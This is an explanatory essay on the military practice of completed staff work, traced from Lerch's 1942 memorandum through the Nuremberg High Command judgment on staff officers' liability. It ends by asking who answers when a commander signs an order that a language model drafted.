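# Completed Staff Work and Language Models: Commanders Signing Documents Drafted by Others

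## What is completed staff work, and what does the commander's signature do?

In completed staff work, a subordinate studies a problem, settles on one answer and writes the document that would put it into effect, so that the superior only has to approve it, usually by signing, or disapprove it. Colonel Archer Lerch's *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work* (1942) is the best-known statement of the practice, a US Army memorandum of seven short paragraphs that military and civilian offices have copied ever since. The practice is older than the name. Commanders of large forces did not write most of the orders issued over their signatures in 1942, and they still don't.

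A commander is the officer with legal authority over a unit. According to *Command and Staff Action* (2020), a U.S. Marine Corps handbook for its staffs, the commander holds this authority, and responsibility for the unit, from appointment until relief. The commander may delegate any part of the authority but remains accountable for everything the unit does or fails to do. For example, if a commander lets the logistics officer decide which trucks go to which battalion, and the ammunition ends up forty miles from the guns, the commander is accountable for the logistics officer's decision.

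A staff officer studies problems, advises and drafts for a commander. The Marine Corps provides a staff at the battalion or squadron level and above, because it expects one person to command unaided only at the lowest levels. The officers work in sections, each designated by a letter and a number. In a general's headquarters, the G-2 handles intelligence, the G-3 operations, the G-4 supply and transport, the G-5 long-range plans and the G-6 communications, and a chief of staff directs them all. None of these officers has any authority over a subordinate unit, yet the Marine Corps also wants its readers to regard the commander and the staff as a single entity. The two statements are compatible because a major in the G-4, who cannot order a battalion to do anything, can draft a sentence that binds the battalion once it goes out as the commander's.

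The staff first writes staff estimates. Each estimate is one section's assessment of the facts, options and risks in its own field, and it ends in a recommendation. The G-4, for example, might conclude that there is enough fuel for the northern route but not for the southern one. The decision then goes into an operation order, the formatted document from which subordinate units learn what they must do, why, and within what limits. According to The Black Vault's copy of *Combat Orders*, an older Army manual, such an order sets out how the force will organise for the fight, the situation, the mission, the commander's decision and plan, and the details of execution. Specialist material goes into annexes at the back. The order also contains the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and intended end state, so that subordinates can still act sensibly when their instructions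 no longer fit the situation. The commander has more reason to write this part personally than any other.

A language model is a computer program that responds to written instructions by producing new text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its developers train it on a very large body of text by having it repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word and adjusting its internal numbers to improve the predictions. Further training, on examples and ratings of good answers, teaches it to follow instructions. When asked for a logistics estimate in the standard format, it will produce one, quite possibly without having been given the fuel figures. Staffs have begun to try these programs on their paperwork, which gives an old memorandum about staff work some new interest. In this report, the drafter is whoever or whatever composes a text, and the signer is the person whose signature gives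 the text its authority.

### The 1942 memorandum, clause by clause

Lerch makes completed staff work a doctrine of his office. He defines it as a staff officer's study of a problem and presentation of a solution in such a form that the head of the division, or the commander, need only indicate approval or disapproval of the "completed action". He stresses those two words because the harder the problem, the more tempting it is to bring it to the chief in pieces. The chief might get separate questions about money, wording and whom to inform, and end up doing the work himself without ever having seen it as a whole.

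The staff officer should therefore work out the details without consulting the chief, however perplexing they become. Lerch says that the officer may and should consult other staff officers, who know the field. He does not explain how to tell a detail from a matter of substance. An officer who has misunderstood what the chief wants, and who takes this rule literally, will carry the misunderstanding through to the finished paper. The U.S. Marine Corps is now less strict and tells staff officers to keep the supervisor informed continually, because actions move too fast to wait for a convenient moment.

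Lerch then writes in the memorandum that the chief "needs answers, not questions". He has in mind the inexperienced officer who, frustrated by a hard problem, wants to ask the chief what to do because the chief seems to find answers easily. The line is about such requests for direction, since the officer's job is to advise the chief on what the chief ought to do. An officer who thinks an instruction is mistaken can still follow the memorandum by drafting the paper he believes the chief should sign instead, though Lerch makes no provision for a chief who has already ruled that paper out. An officer who knew only the slogan would not guess that the U.S. Marine Corps' list of what commanders want from a staff begins with the ability to question authority without fearing it, and later includes a willingness to challenge the status quo.

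Lerch also wants the officer to present a single proposal. The officer must study, write, restudy and rewrite until one action remains, the best of all those considered, and the chief "merely approves or disapproves". This saves the chief's time. It also forces the drafter to choose, where a weaker officer would list the options and leave the choice to a chief who knows the file less well. But the chief doesn't see the rejected options, so he can't easily compare them with the one proposed. On this point too, the Marine Corps has moved some way from the 1942 approach. Its action officer, the staff member in charge of a particular paper, presents the feasible alternatives and recommends one.

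Lerch counts a memorandum as completed staff work if it is written for the chief to send to someone else, but not if it is addressed to the chief. If a prison camp is short of guards, for example, the officer should draft a letter to the personnel division requesting sixty guards by 1 March, ready for the chief to sign, rather than send the chief a note about the shortage with four pages of background. The result should usually be a single document "without accompanying comment", with the officer's views worked out so fully that the chief can make them "his views by simply signing his name".

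The rest of the memorandum depends on that last phrase. Signing the paper makes the staff officer's words the chief's own, even if the chief has done no more than decide to agree with them. The reasoning behind the words stays with the drafter, who has to produce it if the chief asks. Lerch does not expect the chief to ask often, because he thinks a chief will usually recognise the proper result at once. This is a large claim, and he offers no evidence for it. It is most plausible for matters the chief handled himself as a younger officer, and least plausible for the specialist matters on which a chief most needs a staff.

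Lerch allows a rough draft to be untidy and to lack the right number of copies, but it must be complete in every other respect, and the officer may not use it to shift the work of formulating the action onto the chief. He concedes that the system means more work for the staff officer, but says it gives the chief more freedom, protects him from "half-baked ideas", and makes it easier for an officer with a real idea to get it accepted. Lerch is thus offering the drafter influence. An officer who writes the only option presented, in the words that will go out, has a good deal of say over what the headquarters does, whatever his rank.

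The memorandum ends with a test: the officer should ask whether, if he were the chief, he would sign the paper and stake his "professional reputation on its being right". If not, the paper needs more work. Apart from the advice to consult colleagues, this is the only check on quality that Lerch provides. The test is hypothetical, since the drafter will not sign the paper himself. When it works, it does so because the drafter has his own professional reputation and can imagine losing it.

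### Where the text came from

The attribution is good but not perfect. The copy on GovLeaders, a website on public-sector leadership, credits the memorandum to "Colonel Archer J. Lerch", who drafted it for the Provost Marshal General, the head of the Army's military police, and says it was published in the *Army and Navy Journal* of 29 January 1942. The exact day comes from the GovLeaders editors' note; other copies have a later date or none.

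The middle initial is probably wrong. The wartime roster *War Department* (ibiblio) lists Major General Archer L. Lerch as Provost Marshal General, and the archive record for *Memorandum for the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War* (Lerch, 1944) also gives the initial as L. So by July 1944 the man who had drafted for the Provost Marshal General held the post himself, and other people were presumably drafting for him.

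On 9 August 1943 Brigadier G.E.R. Smith issued nearly the same text, as *Completed Staff Work*, to the supply and transport staffs of First Canadian Army. He changed the opening so that the doctrine applied to his own headquarters, signed the document, and did not mention Lerch. By the memorandum's own logic this was not improper, because signing the text made its views his.

He also signed a damaged sentence. In Lerch's third paragraph, the inexperienced officer thinks how easy it would be for the chief to answer. Lerch tells him to resist the impulse to ask and warns that only an officer who does not know the job will give in to it. Smith's version is missing thirteen words from the middle, probably because a typist skipped a line. The remaining sentence is grammatical, but it has lost the instruction and now means that asking the chief appears easy "if you do not know your job". An undated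 copy, Simson Garfinkel's *Doctrine of Completed Staff Work*, has the same gap but keeps Lerch's reference to "this office", so it probably does not descend from the Canadian sheet. More likely, both go back to an earlier copy that already lacked the words. If so, at least one reader had missed the error before the text reached the brigadier, who also missed it, although the text was about taking care before signing.

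### One order, from guidance to signature

Lerch wrote for an office that sent letters. A combat order goes through more steps, and the commander is involved earlier. The cover of the U.S. Army's 1997 manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*, charts the steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, the development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action, and the production of orders. In 2022, the U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production*, or FM 5-0, replaced six chapters and four appendices of the 2014 edition of FM 6-0, the Army's manual on commanders and staffs. Stenson (2022) reported in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* that FM 5-0 now contains the planning material, including the decision-making process, the formats for orders and the running estimates that staff sections keep up to date. FM 6-0 covers command and control, divided into people,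 processes, networks and command posts.

Suppose a corps orders one of its divisions to seize a river crossing by Friday. According to the U.S. Army's *The Operations Process* (2022), planning normally begins when such an order arrives from the higher headquarters. The division sends its brigades a warning order, a short notice that lets them start getting ready. The staff works out what the corps has asked for, and the commander gives guidance: the purpose, the end state, perhaps a preference for crossing at night. The staff then develops two or three courses of action, and each section tests them in its own field. The G-6, for example, estimates whether the division's communications can support each one. The sections present the results to the commander in a decision briefing, a meeting held to get an answer or a choice between courses of action, and the commander picks one.

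At this point the commander has decided, but little of the order has been written. He signs an operation order after making the decision, to confirm that the dozens of pages other people wrote match it. This is the main difference from Lerch's letter about the guards, where the signature was the decision. Checking the order is a narrower task than deciding, but in some ways a harder one, because errors are more likely in the pages than in the decision.

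The operations or plans section normally drafts the basic order, the main text that states the mission and the plan. Specialists draft the rest. In its largest headquarters, the U.S. Marine Corps assigns Annex K (communications) to the G-6, Annex F (dealings with the press and public) to the communication strategy officer, and Annex Q (medical support) to the health service branch officer. The engineers there add their own appendices and tabs.

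Coordination happens during drafting. Every section that the text affects reads it and either concurs or records a nonconcurrence, a formal disagreement with the proposed action. The Marine action officer's job is to anticipate nonconcurrences and resolve as many as possible before the final version circulates. Standing directives go through a fixed chain of clearance. According to Semper Admin Portal's *Directives Management*, a guide to Marine paperwork rules, a draft passes through every affected staff section for its "chop", or mark of clearance, before anyone signs.

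On 8 April 1943 an official circulated a draft directive to speed up the opening of jobs on Army posts to American citizens of Japanese ancestry. The covering memorandum, the War Department's *Employment of American Citizens of Japanese Ancestry in Army Posts and Establishments* (1943), went to the Army's intelligence chief through two civilian personnel divisions and the Provost Marshal General's office, where Lerch's doctrine had originated. The official asked for comment or concurrence and sent earlier readers' points along with the draft, including one personnel director's view that it would help if the letter were an open document. Under Lerch's doctrine, exchanges of this kind should end in a document without accompanying comment, and a chief who sees only that document cannot tell how much argument went into it.

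The staff makes two final checks before the order goes to the commander. In the reconciliation, it compares the basic order with its annexes. In the crosswalk, it compares the order with those of the higher, neighbouring and subordinate headquarters. Marine Corps University's *Signature*, a page in a course on planning, places the commander's approval after both checks and warns that a common mistake is for the commander to sign before the staff has found and corrected all the discrepancies and gaps.

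That can happen when the deadline is close, the commander is available for ten minutes, and the document looks finished. Suppose the basic order has the crossing at 0300 and the artillery annex has the guns lifting their fire at 0330. Before the commander signs, a captain can fix this with a pencil. Afterward, two instructions are in force that would drop shells on the division's own infantry, and correcting them takes a further order, which has to reach everyone who received the original. Armies regularly issue such corrections, called fragmentary orders, to revise the plan as the operation goes on. It is normal to issue one when the enemy's position changes, but needing one to fix a contradiction the staff could have caught before the signature means the checking failed.

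Marine Corps University adds that the commander should review and sign the basic order but need not sign every annex or appendix. This is probably partly because the annexes are long, and partly because they carry out the basic order's plan in detail, so his signature on the order covers them too. A commander who tried to check the radio frequencies in Annex K would be doing the G-6's work less well than the G-6 would. Much of what goes out under the commander's authority is therefore text that he may never have read and has no personal means of judging.

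None of this applies to the smallest units. *Orders Formats and Supplements*, an appendix to an older Army manual, prints full written formats but adds that company commanders will normally receive their orders orally from the battalion and pass them on the same way, using map overlays and terrain models to help. The question of who drafted the text hardly comes up there, because the commander gives the order in person.

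### Signing "for the commander"

Staff officers, rather than the commander, sign much of the paperwork that leaves a headquarters. Each officer signs his own name under the words "for the commander", which identify the authority behind the document. The units that receive it treat it as the commander's.

Colonel John T. Bissell signed one such paper, *Discharge of Japanese From E.R.C*, "for the Assistant Chief of Staff, G-2", the head of Army intelligence. It concerned an August 1942 directive on discharging men from the Enlisted Reserve Corps. An unnamed officer of the division had found the directive ambiguous, because a reader could take it to require or permit the recall of soldiers of Japanese ancestry whom the Army had moved to the reserve because it believed them subversive. Bissell recommended an amendment that would clearly exclude soldiers of Japanese ancestry from recall. As worded,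 this covers all of them, including men whom nobody suspected. One officer found the problem, another signed the recommendation, and it carried the authority of a third, who may not have seen it. A reader of the signed page cannot tell who extended a concern about suspected men to all soldiers of Japanese ancestry.

This layering extends to the top of the War Department. Its *Staff Officers' Field Manual* (1940), which was in print before Lerch wrote, appeared by order of the Secretary of War, over the name of General George C. Marshall as Chief of Staff, with another name beneath under the word "Official". That last entry is an authentication. The official certifies that the authority named above issued the text, but need not agree with any of it. The officers who wrote the manual are not named in the signature block.

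Organisations limit the delegation of signature authority. Under the U.S. Army's (2021) rules on publications, the Secretary of the Army delegates the authentication of departmental publications to an administrative assistant, except for Army directives and the department's general orders. The Marine Corps calls for delegations of signature authority to be in writing. Without some such limit, a junior officer could commit the headquarters to nearly anything by signing "for the commander".

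The arrangement is tolerable because, under the rule on delegation, a commander can delegate the authority to sign but keeps the responsibility. An officer who signs for the commander uses the commander's authority, and the commander remains accountable for the paper, even if he first sees it after something has gone wrong. Whether the officer can also be punished for it is a separate legal question.

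A commander is therefore responsible before he signs anything. He answers for the order he signs, the annexes he leaves unsigned, whatever the chief of staff signs on his behalf, and the order that nobody wrote in time. His signature makes the order binding on everyone it addresses. Until then it binds nobody, because staff officers cannot command subordinate units. Signing is also the last point at which the one person who answers for the result can easily say no. The Marine Corps University warns about commanders who use up that opportunity too early. Lerch's confidence that the chief will recognise a proper result at once makes it tempting to use it up without much reading.

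The drafter's work continues after the commander signs. In the 2020 handbook, as in the memorandum it echoes, the staff presents a problem and a recommendation in a form the commander need only approve or disapprove. But the handbook's version, which the U.S. Marine Corps calls "completed staff action", also includes coordinating with all affected sections beforehand and supervising afterwards to make sure that units receive the order, understand it and comply. A Marine staff officer who wrote an unclear paragraph is therefore likely to hear about it from the battalions.

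### Whether staffs can do the work

All of this presupposes a competent staff, and Army Colonel David Meyer has argued that US doctrine does too little to produce one. In *Army Staff Doctrine Development toward Mission Command and the Decline in Staff*, Meyer (2018) reviewed the guidance for staff officers in nearly thirty Army manuals published between 1938 and 2017. He found that the manuals of the 1940s treated the staff as little more than an extension of the commander, while those of the 1950s and 1960s gave it a distinct role. From the 1970s, each new edition had more about the commander and less about the staff, until the manuals gave staff officers the clear task of supporting the commander but no guidance on how to do it.

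His evidence that this does harm comes from the Army's training centres. In fiscal year 2016, 98 of the 302 observations that called for improvement fell under the task of conducting the operations process, the broad heading for planning and controlling operations. Trainers in a separate programme found that same year that staffs prepared poor estimates, which limited their commanders' ability to decide. This is troubling for a signer because a commander who approves a course of action based on a weak estimate has very little else to go on. Meyer proposes borrowing from business theory, where writers such as Henry Mintzberg give managers a defined job distinct from that of the leader they serve.

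Meyer's criticism of the manuals is more convincing than his claim that they have made staffs worse. His training figures come from 2016 and 2017, and without comparable figures from the 1960s they cannot show that staffs did better when the manuals said more about them. There may be other causes, such as frequent changes of personnel, which a manual can't prevent. The Marine Corps names these as a difficulty in building a staff, even though its handbook covers the staff officer's duties at great length. Meyer himself says only that his conclusion "appears" to be the case, and he lays some of the blame on what the Army's staff college teaches.

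The complaint recurred five years later in the U.S. Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision-Making in LSCO* (2023), a paper on large-scale combat that draws on several command-post exercises. The paper examines how staffs identify the information a commander must have in order to decide. It reports that staffs departed from doctrine and attributes the gap to how they apply the doctrine, their training, or the doctrine itself, without settling which.

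## Who answers for a draft, the officer who wrote it or the commander who signed it?

When a weak estimate leads to a bad order, the commander is accountable for the order. The officer who wrote the estimate may also be accountable, and armies have disagreed about how much. The Prussian army and its German successors assigned the most responsibility to staff officers. They trained a small group of general staff officers, put one beside each senior commander as chief of staff, and treated him as jointly responsible with the commander for the soundness of his advice.

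### Shared responsibility in the German staff

*The Prussian German General Staff System and Its Impact* (Millotat, 1991) explains that the General Staff officer relieves the commander of technical details, as staff officers do in every army, but that his main task is to advise the commander on all matters. The commander must listen to this advice, and the officer then shares responsibility for it.

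Millotat, a colonel in the German Army, expanded on this in the Strategic Studies Institute's *Understanding the Prussian-German General Staff System* (1992). The officer may disagree with the commander and press him to make a decision, whether or not the commander has asked for help. Only the commander decides, and the officer then carries out the decision loyally. General Hans von Seeckt, a chief of staff in the First World War, compared the arrangement to a marriage: the two men settle the matter in private, present one decision, and keep any quarrel to themselves. To Seeckt it made no difference which of them signed the order. Allied commanders in NATO have found this arrangement hard to accept, and often mistake a German officer's unrequested advice for insubordination. Lerch's staff officer also brings his chief a finished opinion, but he has no right to a hearing.

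Until 1938, according to the Strategic Studies Institute study, the chief of staff of a German army corps could record his disagreement with the commander's decision in the war diary, the official record of operations. General Ludwig Beck, who headed the Army's general staff until 1938, had the question of joint responsibility for command examined, and the examiners found that nobody had ever put it in writing. They proposed that the wartime manual make the commander alone accountable. Beck refused because the old practice had worked. His successor, Franz Halder, restricted the right to record dissent from 1938 and dropped joint responsibility from the new manual, which the Army issued in 1939.

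Halder's rule is a little unclear. In Millotat's account, the commander alone was responsible, both inside the army and outside it, yet the staff officer was to treat every problem as if the responsibility were his, and he remained "internally" responsible. This probably means that the commander answered to everyone else, while the staff officer answered to the commander for the quality of his advice. The change also removed evidence of whether a chief of staff had opposed an order or been enthusiastic about it, unless other papers happened to show this.

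*A transitory phenomenon*, an article on German commanders and chiefs of staff from 1866 to 1918, argues that commanders, including those from royal families, had far more influence than their chiefs of staff. By this account, the most famous chief, General Erich Ludendorff, was not typical. He served under Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg in the First World War, and many historians have treated him as the real commander and Hindenburg as the front man. The article also argues that chiefs of staff had power partly because of the limits of the telephone and early radio. They lost much of that power after the empire collapsed and radio improved, and by 1939 they had little left.

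Millotat disagrees about the princes, because he thinks the chiefs of staff really commanded their armies. If the article is right, shared responsibility normally meant a duty to advise well, and seldom meant commanding in someone else's name. Either way, the chiefs had largely lost their special position by the time the Second World War began. The staff officers tried after it had served under a rule that made only the commander answerable to outsiders, and several told the court much the same thing.

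### What the tribunal decided in 1948

In the US Military Tribunal Nuremberg's *High Command Trial* (1948), three American judges convicted eleven senior members of the German armed forces and acquitted two. Some of the defendants had commanded armies in the field, and others had worked at headquarters, turning Hitler's wishes into orders.

The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The German High Command Trial* (1949) reproduces the judges' reasoning about the defendants' conflicting accounts of staff work. Commanders said they had to leave some functions to their chiefs of staff and sometimes had not known of orders issued under their authority. Staff officers said a commander was solely responsible for whatever his headquarters did in his name. The judges accepted neither claim as a complete defense. Accepting both would have left nobody responsible for an order that the staff wrote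 and the commander never read.

The judges recognised that commanders often did not see the orders signed on their behalf. But commanders normally heard about these orders, and the judges presumed that an order expressed the commander's will unless he repudiated it. To convict a commander, they required a personal failing, either an act traceable to him or a neglect of his subordinates so gross that it amounted to acquiescence.

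The judges reasoned that an idea has no effect in an army until someone turns it into a proper order. They therefore held that a staff officer commits a crime himself if he puts an idea that is criminal under international law into the form of a military order, or personally sees to the order's distribution. The defendants had testified that they sometimes modified their superiors' wishes in the interests of legality and humanity. The judges reasoned that officers who could soften an order could also use that power for other ends, so they were not "mere transcribers of orders".

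General Walter Warlimont was deputy chief of the operations staff in the Armed Forces High Command. He assigned the staff's work, examined and signed its drafts, and sent them to his superior, General Alfred Jodl. The US Military Tribunal Nuremberg sentenced him to life imprisonment. His drafting of criminal orders was a large part of the case against him, but he had also sent messages that applied such orders to particular prisoners.

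The Commissar Order of June 1941 called for the killing of captured Soviet political officers. The idea did not originate with Warlimont, who received a draft from the Army. He sent it to the legal department, added two parts, passed it to Jodl, and later signed the covering letter sent with the order. The judges found that he had helped shape its final form and that nothing he contributed had softened it.

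Warlimont's part in the Commando Order of October 1942 is better documented. On 7 October Hitler announced on the radio that German troops must slaughter British sabotage units in combat. The next day Warlimont had to turn the announcement into an order, and one of his subordinates wrote down what Warlimont wanted in it. Troops who temporarily arrested such men were to hand them over, after interrogation, to the SD, the security service of the SS. The prisoners were not to go to prisoner-of-war camps under any circumstances. Neither point had been in the broadcast, but both appear in the order Hitler issued on 18 October.

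Warlimont told the judges that Jodl had given him detailed instructions, that he had hoped to sabotage the order by consulting other departments, and that his responsibility ended when Hitler wrote the final version himself. The judges had his instructions to his staff, the drafts of 14, 15 and 17 October with his initials, and changes in his handwriting, and they concluded that the additions were his own. They also pointed out that he had told his staff to work quickly, which seems inconsistent with trying to sabotage the order. Hitler had Warlimont's ideas in front of him when he wrote the final version, and he used some of them. The drafter therefore remained responsible for what he had put into the text, even though the signer had rewritten it.

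Another order fixed how many people the army would shoot for each German soldier killed. Warlimont claimed that someone had replaced the middle page of his draft, and he recalled talk at headquarters that Hitler had added a zero to the figures 5 and 10. The judges could readily believe the story about the zeros, but they held that the draft was illegal whatever the figures were, and would have been even if Warlimont had left a blank for his superiors to fill in.

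The judges cleared him of some other charges. The sections under him had prepared many orders on the use of prisoners' labour, but the judges could not connect him personally with its illegal use, and they did not consider supervising the office that produced the orders enough to convict him.

### The lawyer who edited, and the chiefs of staff

Rudolf Lehmann headed the legal department of the same high command. The most serious charge against him concerned the Barbarossa Jurisdiction Order of 1941, which removed civilians in the occupied Soviet Union from the military courts' jurisdiction and let field officers deal with suspects as they saw fit. According to the US Military Tribunal Nuremberg, Lehmann prepared a draft on 28 April and in early May received a rival draft from General Müller of the Army that included some of Halder's ideas. Lehmann conferred with Müller and others, and a fourth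 version went to Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, who signed it with a few minor changes. The judges called this process an excellent example of how a staff turns an original idea into an order.

The judges then went through Lehmann's changes. In his favour, he had left out the inflammatory language of the Army's first draft and some words that covered inhabitants who merely intended to fight. Against him, he had insisted that the courts have no jurisdiction at all, whereas Müller wanted them to hear doubtful cases. Lehmann feared that the courts would acquit people for lack of evidence and that Hitler would then call the courts too lenient. The judges called this provision "one of the most vicious parts of the order", and observed that it had obviously not come from Hitler, Keitel or Jodl. By adding it, Lehmann made the order more murderous than his superiors had asked for.

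Lehmann had made only an immaterial change to the wording of one paragraph of the Commissar Order, and the judges found no criminal connection. They could not find that he had made the Commando Order any more vicious, but they convicted him over it because he knew it was criminal and had helped to produce it. The distinction seems to depend on how much he helped. A drafter who knows an order is criminal can be guilty without having supplied its worst idea, as long as he did a real part of the work. Lehmann was sentenced to seven years in prison.

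General Otto Wöhler was chief of staff of the 11th Army and had no command over subordinate units. The judges did not hold him responsible for his commander's crimes merely because they had worked together. When he learned of a massacre at Kodyma, they expected him only to report it to his commander. But they did hold him responsible for what he signed on behalf of the headquarters. One order of September 1941 provided for shooting civilians, including boys and girls, who were "sufficiently suspected" of spying, sabotage or partisan activity. Wöhler said that the order was not meant literally. The judges thought that it was, and added that if the wording had been a mistake, the chief of staff should have corrected it. They sentenced him to eight years in prison, partly for what he did later as a commander.

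Eight months before this judgment, another American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted two chiefs of staff in the Hostages case, which concerned reprisal killings in south-eastern Europe. The Jewish Virtual Library lists eight convictions and the acquittals of Hermann Foertsch and Kurt von Geitner. Foertsch had been chief of staff of the Southeast Command. Von Geitner had been chief of staff to the military commanders in Serbia and Greece, according to Military Wiki's *Hostages Trial*.

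In the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 7* (1948), the defense argued that a chief of staff resembles a court clerk, who has no duty to check whether a sentence is right and whom nobody blames if it later proves to be a miscarriage of justice. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project, Field Marshal Wilhelm List, the senior commander in the case, contended that he had never signed an order to kill hostages. He was sentenced to life in prison.

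Defense lawyers in the High Command case relied on the two acquittals. The judges replied, in the text that the United Nations War Crimes Commission published, that these were findings of fact about particular men. They accepted the earlier ruling as sound law, but not as a rule that a commander's guilt clears his chief of staff. The Hostages tribunal had accepted that Foertsch knew of unlawful killings, but acquitted him because the prosecution had not proved any responsible act of his own. The comparison with a clerk, who only writes down the sentence a judge has pronounced, is therefore fair to some staff officers but not to others such as Lehmann, who wrote part of the order himself.

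This is the reasoning of one tribunal. The defence immediately filed a motion arguing that it contradicted other Nuremberg judgments on basic points of law, but the judges saw no conflict and overruled the motion. Their reasoning concerns crimes committed by people who knew what they were writing. It would not make a G-4 a criminal for getting the fuel figures wrong, though he would still answer to his commander for the error under whatever rule his army has.

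### Whether a commander may rely on a model's draft

The judges left commanders some protection. They said that modern war is decentralised and a high commander cannot keep himself informed of every detail, so he has the right to assume that "responsible subordinates" will lawfully execute the details he entrusts to them. The United Nations War Crimes Commission reproduced this part of the judgment. A commander who signs the basic order and leaves the annexes to specialists relies on a similar assumption every time, and it is not obvious that he may still do so when a language model has drafted the annex.

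There is a decent case that a commander may sign a model's draft without checking every detail. The judges' practical reason was that a commander has no time to read the details, and that applies whoever or whatever prepares them. Commanders already rely on range tables, navigation equipment and supply software that they could not check for themselves, and nobody calls them reckless if they had good grounds for trusting the equipment. If a model had drafted five hundred fuel annexes with fewer errors than the G-4's own officers, the commander would seem to have better grounds for trusting it than for trusting a captain who joined the headquarters last week.

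However, the judges referred to "responsible" subordinates. They regarded German staff officers' rank and careful selection by the army as signs of how wide their responsibilities were. The law also binds a responsible subordinate separately from the commander. If Lehmann writes a criminal provision into a draft and the commander reasonably relies on him, the commander may escape punishment but Lehmann goes to prison. If the commander relies directly on a model, there is no such subordinate, so extending the assumption to the model would excuse the commander and leave no one else to answer for the draft.

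An annex also differs from a range table, which gives a number in answer to a question somebody has already framed. The annex contains choices, such as whom a battalion may detain or which road refugees may use. It makes sense to entrust these choices to a subordinate partly because he has a duty to notice and refuse unlawful instructions.

The argument against reliance is the stronger one when no one stands between the model and the commander. Usually there is an adopting officer, a staff officer who checks the model's draft and puts it forward as his own work. The commander can rely on this officer as the judges allowed, but the officer can't rely on the model in the same way. He has to treat it as equipment and be able to say why he trusted it with this particular task. If a headquarters sends the model's drafts for signature without such an officer, the commander has entrusted the details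 to nobody and has probably lost the protection. All this is an inference from a judgment that wasn't written with software in mind, and a court might set different limits on reliance.

### What a staff officer can lose

Staff officers are rarely prosecuted. Day to day, the penalties that superiors and colleagues can impose without a court are more likely to keep a drafter careful.

The Strategic Studies Institute study shows that the German general staff had many such sanctions. In 1936 about 1,000 officers took the examination that led to staff training, and about 150 entered the War Academy. Instructors assessed them throughout the course. Those who fell short usually went to the War Ministry, or became senior adjutants or tactics instructors. The rest served on probation for up to eighteen months before they could wear the general staff's insignia.

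In the First World War, the Supreme Army Command increasingly held chiefs of staff, rather than their commanders, responsible for mistakes in handling large formations. It replaced five chiefs of staff in the 3rd Army between September 1914 and the armistice without once consulting the army's commander, Karl von Einem, who wrote in his memoirs that he was deeply hurt.

A staff officer also has a record, written by people who have watched him work, that goes with him from post to post, and a court can use it as evidence. Wöhler denied knowing that police units attached to his army had murdered about 90,000 people in its area. The US Military Tribunal Nuremberg replied that only a grossly incompetent chief of staff could have missed this, and that his commanders' reports on him ruled out incompetence. The good reports were not decisive, because the judges also had documents with his initials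 on them, but they took away the one excuse that might have helped him.

A language model has none of this to lose. Nobody can imprison it, reduce it in rank or send it to teach tactics at a school. It has no professional reputation to stake, so Lerch's closing test does not apply to it. It also has no career. A headquarters may use one version this year and another the next, and a superior's opinion of last year's annexes will not affect where the old version is used.

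One objection is that this takes punishment too seriously, since armies remove officers largely to get better work. A headquarters that finds a model unreliable can restrict it to easier tasks, stop using it, or ask the developer to retrain it. The developer can also lose the contract. These measures may well improve later drafts, perhaps more reliably than a reprimand improves a tired officer's work. But they put pressure on the people who build and choose the model, and mostly after somebody has noticed a failure. An officer who fears for his reputation rereads his draft before anyone has complained. And if the order has killed the wrong people, their families may not accept better software as a sufficient response.

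### The responsibility gap and the nearest officer

Long before language models could draft an order, philosophers worried about machines that nobody is responsible for. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that we can fairly hold a person responsible for a machine only if that person knows enough about how it will behave and has enough control over it. A machine that learns behaves in ways that its manufacturer could not predict and its operator cannot control, so nobody meets these conditions for some of its actions. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

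Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He asked who would be responsible if such a weapon did something that would normally be called a war crime. He argued that blaming the programmers would be unfair if they had warned that the weapon might choose wrongly, or could not have foreseen the choice. The commanding officer who sent the weapon out did not make the choice either, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less his orders determine what it does. Blaming the machine is pointless because nobody can punish it. Sparrow held that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

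A drafting model is an easier case than Sparrow's weapon, because its text harms nobody until one person has adopted it and another has signed it, and both can read it first. But responsibility can still be hard to assign. Suppose a model puts one wrong grid reference into a sixty-page order, and the wrong reference is the location of a hospital. The adopting officer checks a sample of the references, as his headquarters has told him to, but the sample doesn't include that one. The developer could not have predicted this particular error, and the officer did what a reasonable officer would do. If a lieutenant had typed the number instead, there would be one more person to question. He would be to blame if he had been careless, but if he had taken proper care, the human headquarters would have a responsibility gap too.

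In practice, people tend to find somebody to blame, and Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, was concerned that they blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision. Elish's moral crumple zone is a person who protects an automated system by taking the blame when it fails, despite having had only limited control over it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on the operators and the pilots. In a headquarters, the obvious candidate is the adopting officer, perhaps a captain who has forty minutes to check sixty pages from the model.

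The standard reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that responsibility passes to the people who use the machine. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Sven Nyholm (2018) argued that automated cars and weapons act in collaboration with the people who set their goals and supervise them, and that we should look for responsibility among those people. The reply is more convincing for a draft than for a weapon, because a person adopts the text in an act separate from drafting it.

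The High Command judgment supports the reply where the officer knows what the text contains. The judges held a staff officer liable for putting a criminal idea into the form of an order "either himself or through subordinates under him", so he need not have composed the words. Warlimont answered for the instructions his subordinate wrote down for the Commando Order, and an officer who had a model write such an order would be in much the same position. Lehmann could not escape liability by showing that the basic idea was Hitler's, and an officer who said the model suggested it would probably do no better. Lawyers who blamed software for what they filed in court have not escaped responsibility either.

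Responsibility for errors that nobody noticed is harder to assign, because the judges required knowledge before they would convict a drafter. An army has to rely on discipline and the informal sanctions for these errors, and it must decide whom to apply them to. The adopting officer can fairly answer for what a careful officer would have caught in the time he had. Blaming him for everything would be convenient, but it would confirm Elish's fear. Whoever set the deadline should answer for it, and whoever approved the model for this type of annex should answer for that approval. The developer should answer for any claims about reliability that led the army to buy the model.

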